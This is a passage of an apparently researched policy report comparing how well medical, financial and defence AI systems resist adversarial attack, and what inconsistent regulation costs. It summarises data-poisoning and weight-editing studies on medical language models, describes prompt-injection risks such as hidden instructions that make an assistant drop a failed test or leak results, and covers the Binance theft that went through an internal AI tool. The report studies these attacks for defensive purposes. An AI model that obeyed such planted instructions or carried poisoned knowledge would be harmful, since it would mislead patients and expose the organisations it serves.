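An attacker can also corrupt a medical model before a hospital buys it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated this with The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on common medical benchmarks.

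The 0.001% figure is the share of training tokens that were false, or one in 100,000. It doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds or how many patients would get bad advice. This attack requires no access to the model or the developer's computers, only the ability to publish text that the developer will collect. The researchers trained their own models for the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

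The earlier paper *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) assumed a much more powerful attacker, one who could edit the model's weights. The researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of the weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other medical tasks stayed the same. A hospital can stop someone from editing the weights by locking down its copy of the model, but this doesn't undo misinformation that the developer had already collected in the training data.

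### Credit, fraud and trading models

In finance, attackers can often use the same channels as ordinary customers, such as loan applications, payments and trades. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on these attacks and sorts them into 17 types. For example, an attacker might mislabel records that a fraud model learns from, change a few details of a payment, or adjust a company's accounts in ways that still add up. Other attackers build a substitute for a bank's secret model and look for attacks that work on both.

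Experiments on financial models are hard to interpret because real attackers can't change every input. A loan applicant can exaggerate an income but can't easily erase a past default, and an income of $4 million on an application for a small car loan would attract attention. If researchers let the attacker change any field by any amount, they will report a higher success rate than a real applicant could achieve, and so understate the model's robust accuracy.

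Cartella and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted attacks designed for images to the tables of data that fraud models use, and reported a perfect success rate in their experiments. They also applied the attacks to a fraud-detection system in real use and concluded that the threat was serious. Testing a system in use comes closer to measuring actual protection than most laboratory work does, but results from one system are weak evidence about banks in general.

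Attacking a trading model costs money because the attacker has to place orders. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum et al., 2021) therefore limits the size of the manipulation to reduce the attacker's costs. An attack that fools a trading model every time is harmless if the attacker has to spend more on orders than the deception earns. A medical attacker who wants to hide a tumour doesn't have to weigh trading costs against earnings, so equal success rates in the two fields wouldn't mean equal danger.

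Zeng and colleagues point out that much financial data is proprietary, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. There is also little research on the newest systems. In *CyberAId*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) describe peer-reviewed work on language-model agents for financial cybersecurity as sparse, and say that agent designers rarely treat resistance to attack as a main requirement. They are building a security platform for banks, so they have reason to emphasise the gap. A lack of published tests doesn't mean banks are badly protected, since a bank that tests its models thoroughly has little reason to publish the results.

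### Military perception systems

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot built to detect people. Engineers working for DARPA spent six days training it with a group of Marines who walked around it. All eight Marines then managed to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

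The Marines couldn't inspect the model, but they had supplied its training examples, so they could work out that it had only seen people walking. The robot was a prototype in a field trial, so the test was more realistic than most laboratory experiments. But the sample was very small. Even if the eight attempts were independent, eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69% (at 95% confidence).

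*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) describes patterned patches designed to hide large military equipment from an object detector used on aerial surveillance images. A patch covering only a small part of an object could stop the detector from finding it. The researchers designed the patches with access to the detector, which an enemy would have only after capturing or copying one. They also tested the patches on a research model, not a system in military service.

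DARPA's GARD programme had the same limitation. Secrecy distorts the published record even more in defence than in finance. An army would have good reason to hide a finding that its best drone was easy to fool, and it might also hide how it knew that the drone was very hard to fool.

### Do organisations test for attacks?

A survey could compare sectors directly by asking banks, hospitals and defence contractors how they test their AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an early example, reports interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The findings are useful as history, but the interviews took place before language-model assistants were common, and 28 organisations are too few to compare sectors.

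Newer surveys may ask about attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI models. Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026) reports on the consultancy EY's survey of 500 senior corporate security leaders. In it, 96% called AI-enabled attacks a significant threat, and 48% estimated that AI had played a part in at least a quarter of their organisation's incidents over the past year. These figures don't show how many of the organisations test their own models.

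A survey on the right subject could still mislead if researchers asked only whether an organisation tests its AI against attacks, because a very weak test would count. They would need to ask what the testers knew, how many attempts they made, whether they were independent and what happened after they found a weakness. Ideally, the researchers would also see some test records, because respondents may exaggerate.

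Another approach is to audit the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises medical devices. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only on data that had already been collected. They were studying clinical evidence, but researchers could use the same method to count how many summaries mention a test for adversarial examples or data poisoning.

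The count would be hard to interpret. The FDA's draft guidance doesn't list attack tests among the contents of the summary, so a maker could have run excellent tests without leaving any public record of them. An audit would therefore show what patients and hospitals can learn about a device, which matters in itself, but not how well the maker had protected it. It also couldn't compare sectors, because banks don't publish their model validation reports and armies keep many of their test results secret.

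In *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 studies on AI in fields including health, finance, energy and defence. They repeatedly found fragmented rules, heavy compliance burdens for smaller firms, and governance that does not suit the technology. The review supports the claim that rules differ, which is also clear from the rules themselves, but it does not show whether protection differs, because it did not measure how well any organisation resists attacks.

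### What security leaders say

The Internet Security Alliance, a US industry association, put the same four questions to security leaders in defence, energy, health, finance and IT in 2026. It asked what gaps AI had created in their sectors and what policies and governance would help. Larry Clinton, the alliance's president, says the study draws on reports from chief information security officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computer security. The alliance then fed the five reports into AI tools, which picked out eight points that all five had in common. As Clinton summarises them:

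- Organisations are adopting AI faster than they can govern it, even when they have plenty of money.
- Agents need different controls from earlier AI because they can act by themselves.
- Most of the risk comes from what surrounds a model, such as its permissions and data connections.
- Yearly checks can't keep up with systems that change between reviews.
- Attackers move faster than people can review what is happening.
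- The main concerns are fraud, impersonation, tampering with training data and attacks through suppliers.
- Small organisations face the same attackers with far fewer resources.
- All five sectors prefer risk-based incentives to uniform mandates, and think boards should be accountable on the basis of evidence.

Clinton also lists eight things that he says do not yet exist: a common vocabulary for AI risks, a standard for managing AI from installation to retirement, continuous assurance, legal protection for sharing information about attacks on AI, a way to trace where AI components come from, rules for automated defence, funding for small but essential organisations, and enough competent independent assessors. NIST's taxonomy already supplies a vocabulary for the attacks, so his complaint about vocabulary is probably about how it is used. He says that sectors, agencies and vendors classify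 the same system differently.

The agreement between sectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the sector papers each rest on one person's presentation, and only one of the four presenters had the title of chief information security officer. That was JR Williamson of the defence contractor Leidos, who also chairs the alliance's board and presented *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026) rests on a presentation by Jon Brickey, Mastercard's "Cybersecurity Evangelist", *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026) on one by the chief of staff to GE Vernova's security chief, and *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026) on one by the head of strategy at the IT company Kyndryl.

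All four papers are linked to the same board meeting in July 2026, although Clinton stresses that the sectors prepared their reviews separately. The alliance is an industry association and had already chosen a policy model in which government relies mainly on incentives and shared resources instead of mandates, so its members' reported preference for incentives is not surprising.

Using AI to extract common points can also hide disagreements. Brickey wants government to "stop writing more rules and start aligning incentives". Williamson wants AI certification, similar to the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, to be a condition of contracts. A summary could describe both proposals as risk-based policy, but a small supplier could lose its contract under Williamson's.

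The defence paper ranks adversarial manipulation and data poisoning fifth out of eight risks, but it counts indirect prompt injection, which is also an attack on AI, under the top risk, the use of tools by agents. Grouping the risks differently could therefore make adversarial robustness look more or less important, even if the threat stayed the same.

The study is still useful as testimony from people who see these problems at work. Its third point fits the evidence from experiments, since the same weakness in a model can do little or great harm depending on what the model is allowed to do. But Clinton says the sectors have similar problems and differ in the consequences of failure, which doesn't show that one sector is better protected than another. If the point about small organisations is right, protection may differ more between a large and a small bank than between a large bank and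 a large hospital.

### What does the Binance theft show?

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the exchange's account of the attack:

1. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his work and colleagues.
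2. In September, someone posing as an employer contacted a second engineer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

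The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps used familiar methods, including stolen credentials and an overly broad permission. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but he played down AI's role in most of the attack, including the fake interviews.

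The theft shows that an organisation's own AI can help an intruder move from one computer to another. How much it shows about adversarial robustness depends on how the attackers used the AI. If they tricked it with planted instructions, this was a prompt injection. If they simply gave it commands from the engineer's hijacked computer, the AI may have worked as intended and the failure was in access control, so resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

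The theft also doesn't show that financial rules are weaker than others. Binance was already regulated, mainly by Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority, which has since opened a review of the exchange's governance, outsourcing and wallet custody, according to The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026). If the review finds that Binance broke existing rules, the problem was compliance or enforcement, but if Binance followed them all, there is a stronger case that the rules have a gap. Whatever the review finds, the exclusion of generative AI from US bank guidance can't explain the theft, because that guidance is for banks.

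A threat-led penetration test like those under the EU's DORA might have found the route. Testers could have started from an engineer's infected laptop and tried to reach the wallets through any tool accessible from it. But they would have had to think of going through the AI tool, and in late 2026 there were few earlier incidents to give them the idea. Segal calls this the first large incident in which the misuse of a company's own AI appears in the public record.

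Thieves also choose targets for what they can steal. A hospital with the same AI tool and laptops might have been just as easy to enter, but it has no cryptocurrency to take. A record of thefts would make finance look like the weakest sector even if it was the best protected.

Counting reported incidents wouldn't solve this problem, because US defence contractors must report some kinds of attack that hospitals don't have to. Even if attackers fooled the same number of assistants in both sectors, defence contractors could appear to have a much bigger problem in the official figures.

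### Why a difference in success rates isn't enough

Suppose hidden instructions succeeded in 40% of tests on hospitals' AI assistants and 15% of tests on banks'. Researchers would need to rule out several other explanations before crediting bank regulators with the difference.

The testers may have measured different things. Clusmann and colleagues measured the rise in missed cancers, while Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy before and after an attack. The organisers of the contest with 1.8 million injection attempts measured the share that succeeded. These figures can't be compared directly.

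The model may matter more than the sector. In the oncology study, the published success rate ranged from 33% to 67% depending on the model, and averaged 32% for ultrasound and 61% for tissue slides. The researchers ran all the tests in one simulated setting, so differences in regulation can't explain these results. In the surgical study, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 22% of the time under the longest visual attack, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 50% of the time. A sector that updates its models sooner could therefore look better protected even with weaker rules.

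Lawmakers may impose strict rules on a sector because attackers already target it heavily. Researchers comparing sectors might then find more successful attacks where the rules are strictest and wrongly conclude that the rules had failed.

Strict testing rules can make a sector look less well protected. If banks had to hire testers who adapt their attacks and hospitals could use a fixed list of attacks, banks would probably report more failures. They would also know more about their weaknesses and have a better chance of fixing them.

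Most important, laboratory tests usually leave out the safeguards that the rules might have changed. A regulation can lead a hospital to restrict an assistant's permissions, check who may edit its library or require a doctor to approve its notes. A researcher who sends images straight to a commercial model tests none of these safeguards. The large injection contest came closer to a common test, but the organisers set up the agents themselves. None of these studies runs the same attacks against the real defences of banks, hospitals and defence contractors.

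### A study that could separate the causes

A fair comparison between sectors would test organisations that use similar AI for similar work, such as reading documents from strangers. Each would provide a copy of its complete system, including filters, permissions and human checks. One team would attack them all, with the same knowledge of the defences and the same number of attempts. The team could use a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to add a code word to a record, so that success would mean the same thing in a loan file and a clinical note.

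The team would need to test many organisations as well as run many attacks. If the true attack success rate were 40% in one sector and 30% in another, and every result were independent, testing about 350 scenarios in each sector would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But an organisation with weak defences will fail many scenarios for the same reason. With 20 scenarios per organisation and a correlation of 0.3 between results at the same organisation, the team would need about 118 organisations in each sector. Using 200 scenarios per organisation would only reduce that to about 107. The oncology study has a similar limit, since its 594 attacks used images from 18 patients.

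Such a study could establish whether protection differs, but not whether the rules are responsible. To find that out, researchers could test credit-scoring models and fraud detectors before and after December 2027, when Article 15 of the EU AI Act will begin to apply to credit-scoring models but not normally to fraud detectors. The same bank often runs both, with the same security staff and budget, and DORA covers both. In the tests, the attacker would be able to change only what a real applicant or thief could change.

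The figures in this example are invented:

| Type of model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
| Fraud detection | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Both types of model improved, perhaps because banks bought better tools. The extra 15 points for credit scoring would estimate the effect of Article 15, as long as both types would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Researchers could check that assumption by testing both several times before the deadline. They could also track AI that reads medical scans, which has a later deadline, to see whether its resistance improves later than that of credit scoring.

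The first tests would have to take place soon, because banks will prepare before December 2027 and a later start would miss part of the improvement. A bank might also use what it learned from protecting its credit-scoring model to strengthen its fraud detector, which would make Article 15 look less effective than it was. Because of the Act's exemption for older systems, the researchers would also have to record which models the new duties covered.

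Recruiting enough banks may be the hardest part, because those with the weakest protection have the most to fear from participating. Supervisors could help by promising not to use individual results against participants and by publishing only totals. They could also invite banks at random, which would at least show how many refused.

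## What does inconsistent protection cost, and who pays?

Inconsistent rules cost money in two ways. Where a duty is missing or weak, attackers succeed against people a better rule might have protected, and the damage can spread to organisations that took proper care. Where duties overlap, a company pays to prove the same thing several times. Reducing one cost often raises the other. If the US government required hospitals to test their note-taking tools against hidden instructions, it would remove a weakness, but a supplier that already answers banks' questions would have another set of forms to fill in.

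Nobody seems to have published measurements of either cost for attacks on AI. The best guide to the cost of weak spots is an economic model from 2003, and the best guide to the cost of duplication is some rough figures on ordinary cybersecurity rules.

### How one user's weakness reaches others

If a forged payslip fools one bank's AI assistant, only that bank loses money. One organisation's weakness affects others only when something connects them.

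The connection may be data or credentials. A small clinic may have a login to a regional record system, so an attacker who takes over the clinic's assistant could reach patient records from every hospital that uses the system. The Binance thieves did something similar inside a single company, using one engineer's computer to get into his colleagues' systems.

Organisations may also share a supplier. An attacker who breaks into the company that maintains an assistant for a bank, a hospital and a defence contractor could tamper with all three copies. Customers can do little about this alone, because they can't patch software that someone else controls. In December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

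Finally, the users' assistants may run on the same model. An attack that works on one may then work on the others, and CAISI's contest showed that attacks can also carry over between different models. An attacker could practise on a clinic that keeps no logs, then attack a bank. The clinic's lack of logs may add little danger, since the attacker could also rent the model and practise in private. It matters more if the clinic's assistant has the same filters and tools as the bank's, because the attacker couldn't easily reproduce those.

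### Three linked users

Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a small clinic share a store of patient records, and a breach at any of them exposes the whole store. Each year, attackers have a 2% chance of breaching the hospital, a 2% chance of breaching the insurer and a 20% chance of breaching the clinic. These figures are invented, and the three events are independent. The records stay safe only if all three users hold out:

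chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 23.2%

If the hospital halves its risk to 1%, the chance of at least one breach falls to 22.4%. If the clinic halves its risk to 10%, the chance falls to 13.6%, a reduction about twelve times as large.

The clinic may still have no reason to make the improvement. Suppose a breach costs $900,000 and the three users bear equal shares. Halving the clinic's risk would save the group about $86,000 a year, but only $29,000 of that would go to the clinic. If the improvement costs $50,000 a year, the clinic will sensibly refuse. The hospital and the insurer would come out ahead even if they paid the full $50,000 between them, but they would have to know about the weakness and agree to pay for the clinic's security.

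The example depends on several assumptions. If the clinic can open only its own patients' files, its 20% risk matters much less to the others. Halving a risk may also be cheap at the hospital, which might only need to change its settings, and expensive at the clinic, which might need a new system. Attackers also adapt, so if the clinic improves its defences, they may try harder at the insurer.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the breaches are independent. Suppose all three use an assistant built on the same model, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds an injection that works on every copy. If each user's total risk stays the same, this flaw accounts for all the risk at the hospital and the insurer, and some of the risk at the clinic. The chance of at least one breach falls slightly, from 23.2% to 20%, because the breaches coincide. But the chance that all three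 fail in the same year rises from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 50.

Halving the clinic's total risk would leave that 1 in 50 unchanged if the shared flaw remained. The model's supplier could reduce it by finding the flaw before attackers do. The users could also choose different models, or limit what the assistant can do so that a successful injection achieves less. A regulator that examined each user separately would see two strong organisations and one weak one, and could miss the shared flaw.

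Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number of separate ones. A hospital that has to switch off its systems can normally send patients to nearby hospitals, but not if those hospitals have had to switch off the same software.

### Why a firm may wait for others to go first

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms have enough incentive to protect themselves when their risk also depends on what others do. Their main example was airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection, so an airline that screened every bag its own passengers checked in could still have loaded it.

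In the simplest version of the model there are two identical firms, each of which either invests in protection or doesn't. The model has four quantities:

- L is the size of the loss if an attack succeeds.
- p is the chance that an unprotected firm suffers this loss directly.
- q is the chance that an unprotected partner passes a loss on.
- c is the cost of protection, which removes the direct risk but not the risk from the partner.

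A firm whose partner is protected saves pL by investing in protection, so it invests when c is below pL. If the partner is unprotected, the firm may suffer the loss even if it invests. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second loss in the same period does no further damage, so investing helps only in the 1 − q share of cases where the partner passes nothing on. The firm therefore invests only if c is below p(1 − q)L.

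In this example, p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 19, with money in thousands of dollars. A firm would pay up to 20 for protection if its partner is protected, but only up to 18 if its partner isn't. The table gives each firm's expected yearly cost.

| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A invests | A pays 19, B pays 19 | A pays 29, B pays 20 |
| Firm A does not invest | A pays 20, B pays 29 | A pays 28, B pays 28 |

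When neither firm invests in protection, each expects a direct loss of 20. In the 80% of cases without a direct loss, each firm also has a 10% chance of losing 100 through its partner, which adds 8 to its expected loss. A firm that invests alone pays 19 for protection and still expects to lose 10 through its partner.

Both firms would rather pay 19 than 28. But if neither has invested, the first to do so would pay 29 instead of 28, so both wait. If both have invested, a firm that stops would pay 20 instead of 19, so both continue. Each situation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Two firms with the same costs and risks could therefore end up in either one, depending on what each expects the other to do.

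The table also shows that when only one firm invests, it pays 29 while the careless firm pays 20. A bank could be in the investing firm's position if it tests its assistant thoroughly but exchanges data with a partner that doesn't.

### Larger networks make the problem worse

With two firms, waiting for the other is a problem only when protection costs between 18 and 20, a narrow range. How much the range widens with more firms depends on how losses spread. In the airline case, a bomb can explode only once, and a dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are many. According to a National Academies appendix based on the two economists' later work, the degree of underinvestment depends on the nature of the problem.

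Computer networks are worse than airlines in this respect, because an attacker who gets into one machine may be able to damage all the others. If a firm has m unprotected partners, and each has a chance q of passing on a loss, the firm would pay at most pL(1 − q)^m for its own protection. With the same figures as before, if no firm were protected, each would pay at most 7.7 in a network of ten and 0.9 in a network of 30. Each would pay up to 20 if all the others were protected.

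This seems closer than the airline version to AI assistants that share data and credentials. However, the model assumes that protection is complete, while no known defence stops every prompt injection. It also assumes that firms know p, q and L exactly, which no hospital does, and that the chances are fixed, so attackers don't switch to easier targets. Kunreuther and Heal left such switching to a separate paper.

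The model also leaves out failures in which one flaw affects every user directly. A firm then faces the danger even if its partner is careful, so persuading the partner to invest would not remove it.

### What a common minimum changes

If a rule makes both firms invest, neither has to guess what the other will do. The cost of protection determines whether the rule helps and how much enforcement it needs. The next table uses the two-firm figures.

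| Cost of protection | Without a rule | Effect of a rule for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | Both invest | None |
| 18 to 20 | Both invest or neither does | Both invest, and neither then wants to stop |
| 20 to 28 | Neither invests | Both are better off, but each could save money by cheating |
| Above 28 | Neither invests | Both pay more than they save |

When investing costs between 18 and 20, a believable announcement might be enough, because each firm wants to invest once it trusts the other to do so. Between 20 and 28, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 25, for example, both firms are better off if both invest than if neither does, but either could reduce its own cost to 20 by quietly stopping while the other continued. A rule in this range needs inspections or penalties.

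Above 28, the rule makes both firms worse off. It may still be worthwhile if outsiders bear much of the harm, as patients do when a false allergy note leads to the wrong prescription. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of building codes, which partly protect people who lose out when a building they don't own collapses.

A rule doesn't always have to cover everyone. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies the smallest group whose investment would lead all the others to follow. Suppose there are ten linked firms and protection costs 15. If none has invested, none will start, because each would pay at most 7.7. If a regulator makes seven invest, each of the other three has only two unprotected partners and would pay up to 16.2, so all three will invest voluntarily. A rule for banks could improve security at their unregulated suppliers in this way if the suppliers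 have similar costs and potential losses, but a clinic with little money and little to lose may not follow.

The minimum also has to reduce the risk. If a firm can comply by passing a weak test, its partners stay about as exposed as before, and may be worse off if they relax their own checks because it complies.

### How much do overlapping rules cost?

The US government has counted overlapping cybersecurity rules more carefully than it has estimated their cost. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 117 federal rules, issued by 37 agencies, that place cybersecurity duties on private companies. Of these, 80 require companies to report something to the government. Nineteen of the rules are for financial services, 17 for health and five for the defence industry, and some others apply across sectors.

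Fifteen of the 19 financial rules require firms to report incidents, but some apply only to certain types of firm, such as credit unions or futures exchanges, so a bank with one incident doesn't have to file 15 reports. GAO therefore calls the rules "potentially" duplicative. The five defence rules may be no easier for contractors to meet, since GAO generally counted each part of the federal rulebook as one rule, however much it required.

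The count leaves out documents that a company must produce only when a regulator asks for them, and bank examiners may ask about AI in this way. GAO's search terms included "cybersecurity" and "information technology security" but nothing specific to AI. GAO does not estimate what the overlap costs.

An earlier GAO review came closer to measuring the cost of inconsistent rules. It compared the security requirements that four federal agencies set for state governments that hold federal data. According to GAO, between 49% and 79% of the requirements had conflicting details, such as how many failed login attempts should lock a user out. The federal agencies reported spending about $45 million on assessments of state agencies' cybersecurity in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, but that figure includes assessments that would have been necessary even if the agencies had coordinated perfectly. It also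 covers only states, not companies.

The evidence on costs to companies is mostly testimony. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) records complaints from industry that duplication takes resources away from security and keeps small and medium-sized contractors out of some markets. In May 2025, GAO heard from 12 industry representatives across two panels, and in March 2026 it published the views of further participants, some of whom described redundant work. Several panellists said that reporting to many agencies left less time for responding to incidents. They are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in lighter regulation, and nobody measured the time involved.

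The largest figures come from the Internet Security Alliance, the industry association that surveyed security leaders in five sectors. Its *Trump AI Reg Plan Can Work Now on Cyber Security* estimates that removing duplicate rules would save industry $30 billion to $50 billion a year. It multiplies more than 200,000 affected companies by an assumed saving of $150,000 to $250,000 each, so the total is no more reliable than that assumption.

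That assumption looks high. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks of every kind. At that rate, a firm would need labour costs of more than $11 million to spend $150,000 on regulation, and it could save the whole amount only if all of that spending went on duplicate cybersecurity rules. The comparison is rough, because firms also pay outside auditors and buy software, and banks and defence contractors face more rules than most. Still, many of the 200,000 companies are probably too small to save as much as the alliance assumes.

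The Internet Security Alliance counts 304 federal cybersecurity rules, far more than GAO does, and classes 232 of them as duplicative. It also says that only three of 22 agencies accept documents prepared for another agency. If this is right, it identifies a more specific source of waste than the total number of rules does. Its estimate that 40% of industry's cybersecurity budgets go to compliance covers all compliance, including work that improves security.

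These numbers can change meaning as people repeat them. The Internet Security Alliance's *Advanced Tech Can Help Improve Cyber Regulations Now* says GAO found that redundancies make up 49% to 79% of cybersecurity resources. GAO measured the share of requirements with conflicting details in four agencies' rules for states. That share could be high even if the conflicts wasted very little money, for example if two agencies' rules differed on the number of login attempts allowed.

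None of these figures isolates AI, so they can't show what the differences between robustness rules cost. They do suggest that companies find overlapping rules burdensome, and that the cost of the overlap is uncertain by a factor of several.

### Useful differences and wasted work

Some of the cost of different rules pays for better security. A December 2024 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes between differences that come from a regulator's internal habits and those that reflect outside conditions. The habits tend to be arbitrary, and each regulator could in theory change its own. But a regulator may also set different rules for different companies because their risks differ, which can reduce attacks.

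The supplier of the document assistant has five customers who all want evidence that the assistant resists hidden instructions. Suppose a thorough attack test costs $40,000 and each report in a customer's preferred format costs $10,000. The supplier pays $90,000 if all five accept the same test, but $250,000 if each insists on a separate one.

Some of the extra $160,000 pays for useful testing. Testers for a bank should try to get a false income approved, while testers for the contractor should try to extract drawings, and a shared test might do neither well. But the two banks use the assistant in the same way, so a second bank test adds much less.

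The supplier pays these costs first and will try to recover them through its prices. Small companies bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue, because a report costs about the same whatever the company's size. Five reports at $10,000 each would take 2.5% of the revenue of a supplier with sales of $2 million, but 0.0025% for one with sales of $2 billion. If small suppliers leave the market, hospitals and contractors will have fewer to choose from, and more of them will depend on the same model. Duplicated rules could then make a simultaneous failure more likely.

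### Can AI remove the "harmonization tax"?

Jason Healey and Benjamin Pearl argued in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (November 2026) that this problem is becoming less important. They use "harmonization tax" for the cost of compliance tasks that can overwhelm companies while doing little for security. It comes from rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome ("DC-MOB").

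Healey and Pearl expect AI to remove much of this cost, especially where rules are burdensome or duplicate each other, and say that most of the benefit doesn't require the most advanced agents. They still want smarter rules, but they think it has "never been less important" to harmonise them, since a company whose AI can turn one set of records into five reports gains less from a single form.

The argument is convincing for paperwork. O’Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as producing documents, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. They expect AI to follow changes in the law, file reports and correspond with regulators. The supplier's figures show how much depends on this distinction, if AI cuts the cost of writing reports by 80%:

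| | All five customers accept one test | Each customer requires its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Five reports without AI | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total without AI | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| Total with AI-written reports | $50,000 | $210,000 |
| Saving | 44% | 16% |

AI can also reduce the cost of testing. O'Keefe and Frazier include automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches for flaws in another, among the tasks AI can take over. But they also list costs AI can't remove, because some tasks are physical, some rules require human judgement, and others impose a fixed waiting period. An army still has to take a drone into a field to learn whether a painted roof fools it, and a threat-led penetration test of a bank under DORA must still include at least twelve weeks of attacks.

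The law professor Paul Ohm is more optimistic and, as O'Keefe and Frazier report, expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. They agree with much of his argument but expect the remaining costs to be larger than he does. They also point out that cheaper compliance in the future doesn't help a company that has to comply before the tools are ready.

AI can help more with duplicate rules than with conflicting ones. It can notice that two agencies define an incident differently and prepare a report for each, but it can't make one agency accept a test that the other required, or decide which of two incompatible demands a company should obey. Easier reporting also moves some of the work to regulators, who may receive many more pages than their staff can read. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate parts of their own work.

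A compliance assistant is also a new target for attackers. To write five reports, it needs access to records of the company's weaknesses, and it may read documents from suppliers and other outsiders. An instruction hidden in one of those documents could make it leave out a failed test or send the results to an attacker. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that companies themselves may try to manipulate such tools to pass inspection.

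Above all, automating compliance only helps with duties that exist. The US hospital in the earlier comparison has no explicit duty to test its note-taking tool against hidden instructions, so automation would save it some money on other rules but leave its patients just as exposed to a false allergy note.

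## Which proposals would bring the requirements into line, and what would each fix?

Healey and Pearl would leave much of the problem to AI. The other proposals would change the rules, the contracts between companies or the information that regulators share. Some would fill gaps, and others would mainly save companies from proving the same thing twice.

### A common baseline with sector overlays

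The *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford, would have US agencies agree on one set of minimum cybersecurity requirements. Each sector could add requirements only for sector-specific risks that the minimum doesn't adequately cover. The bill concerns cybersecurity in general and doesn't mention AI. Tamponi and colleagues proposed a similar structure for European AI standards, and NIST is using it for its control overlays.

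For the hidden-instruction attack, a baseline and its overlays might divide the work as follows. The details are invented.

| | Common to all sectors | Set by each sector |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list | Hidden instructions in any outside text, image or file that the assistant reads, including documents it retrieves | The outcomes testers try to cause, such as a verified false income or a missing allergy |
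| Test method | Testers attack the complete system, know its defences and may revise each attack 200 times | The number of scenarios, and any extra powers the attacker has |
| Evidence format | Versions and permissions tested, scenarios, attempts, successes, and changes since the test | Who may see the report, and how much of it |
| Pass mark | None | The number of scenarios in which attackers may succeed |

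Suppose bank regulators allow up to two successful attacks in 100 test scenarios, and health regulators allow none in 300. If the scenarios are independent, a bank's assistant that barely passes could be vulnerable in up to about 6% of scenarios, and a hospital's in up to about 1% (at 95% confidence). The gap would reflect a judgement that a false allergy note is worse than a bad loan. Because both tests use the same method, a hospital could use a bank's test report to see how much more testing it needs.

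The shared threat list would remind device makers and hospitals to test for prompt injection, which the FDA's draft list omits. But a baseline needs a regulator with the power to apply it, and the only new power the Senate bill would give agencies is to grant waivers in a trial. The US health department could probably apply a baseline to the hospital's note-taking tool, because HIPAA already protects the integrity of patient records. The bank agencies would first have to decide how to treat generative AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. To cover the defence contractor's purchasing assistant, the Pentagon would have to write the baseline into its contracts.

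Overlays could also grow until the sectors differ as much as they do now. In GAO's March 2026 report on a panel of industry representatives, one participant complained that federal rules going beyond their industry's baseline were duplicative and did not improve outcomes. Peters and Lankford would require each regulator to identify the risk that the minimum misses. That would discourage additions made from habit, but the committee in their bill could only advise a regulator that ignored the requirement.

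### One test for several regulators

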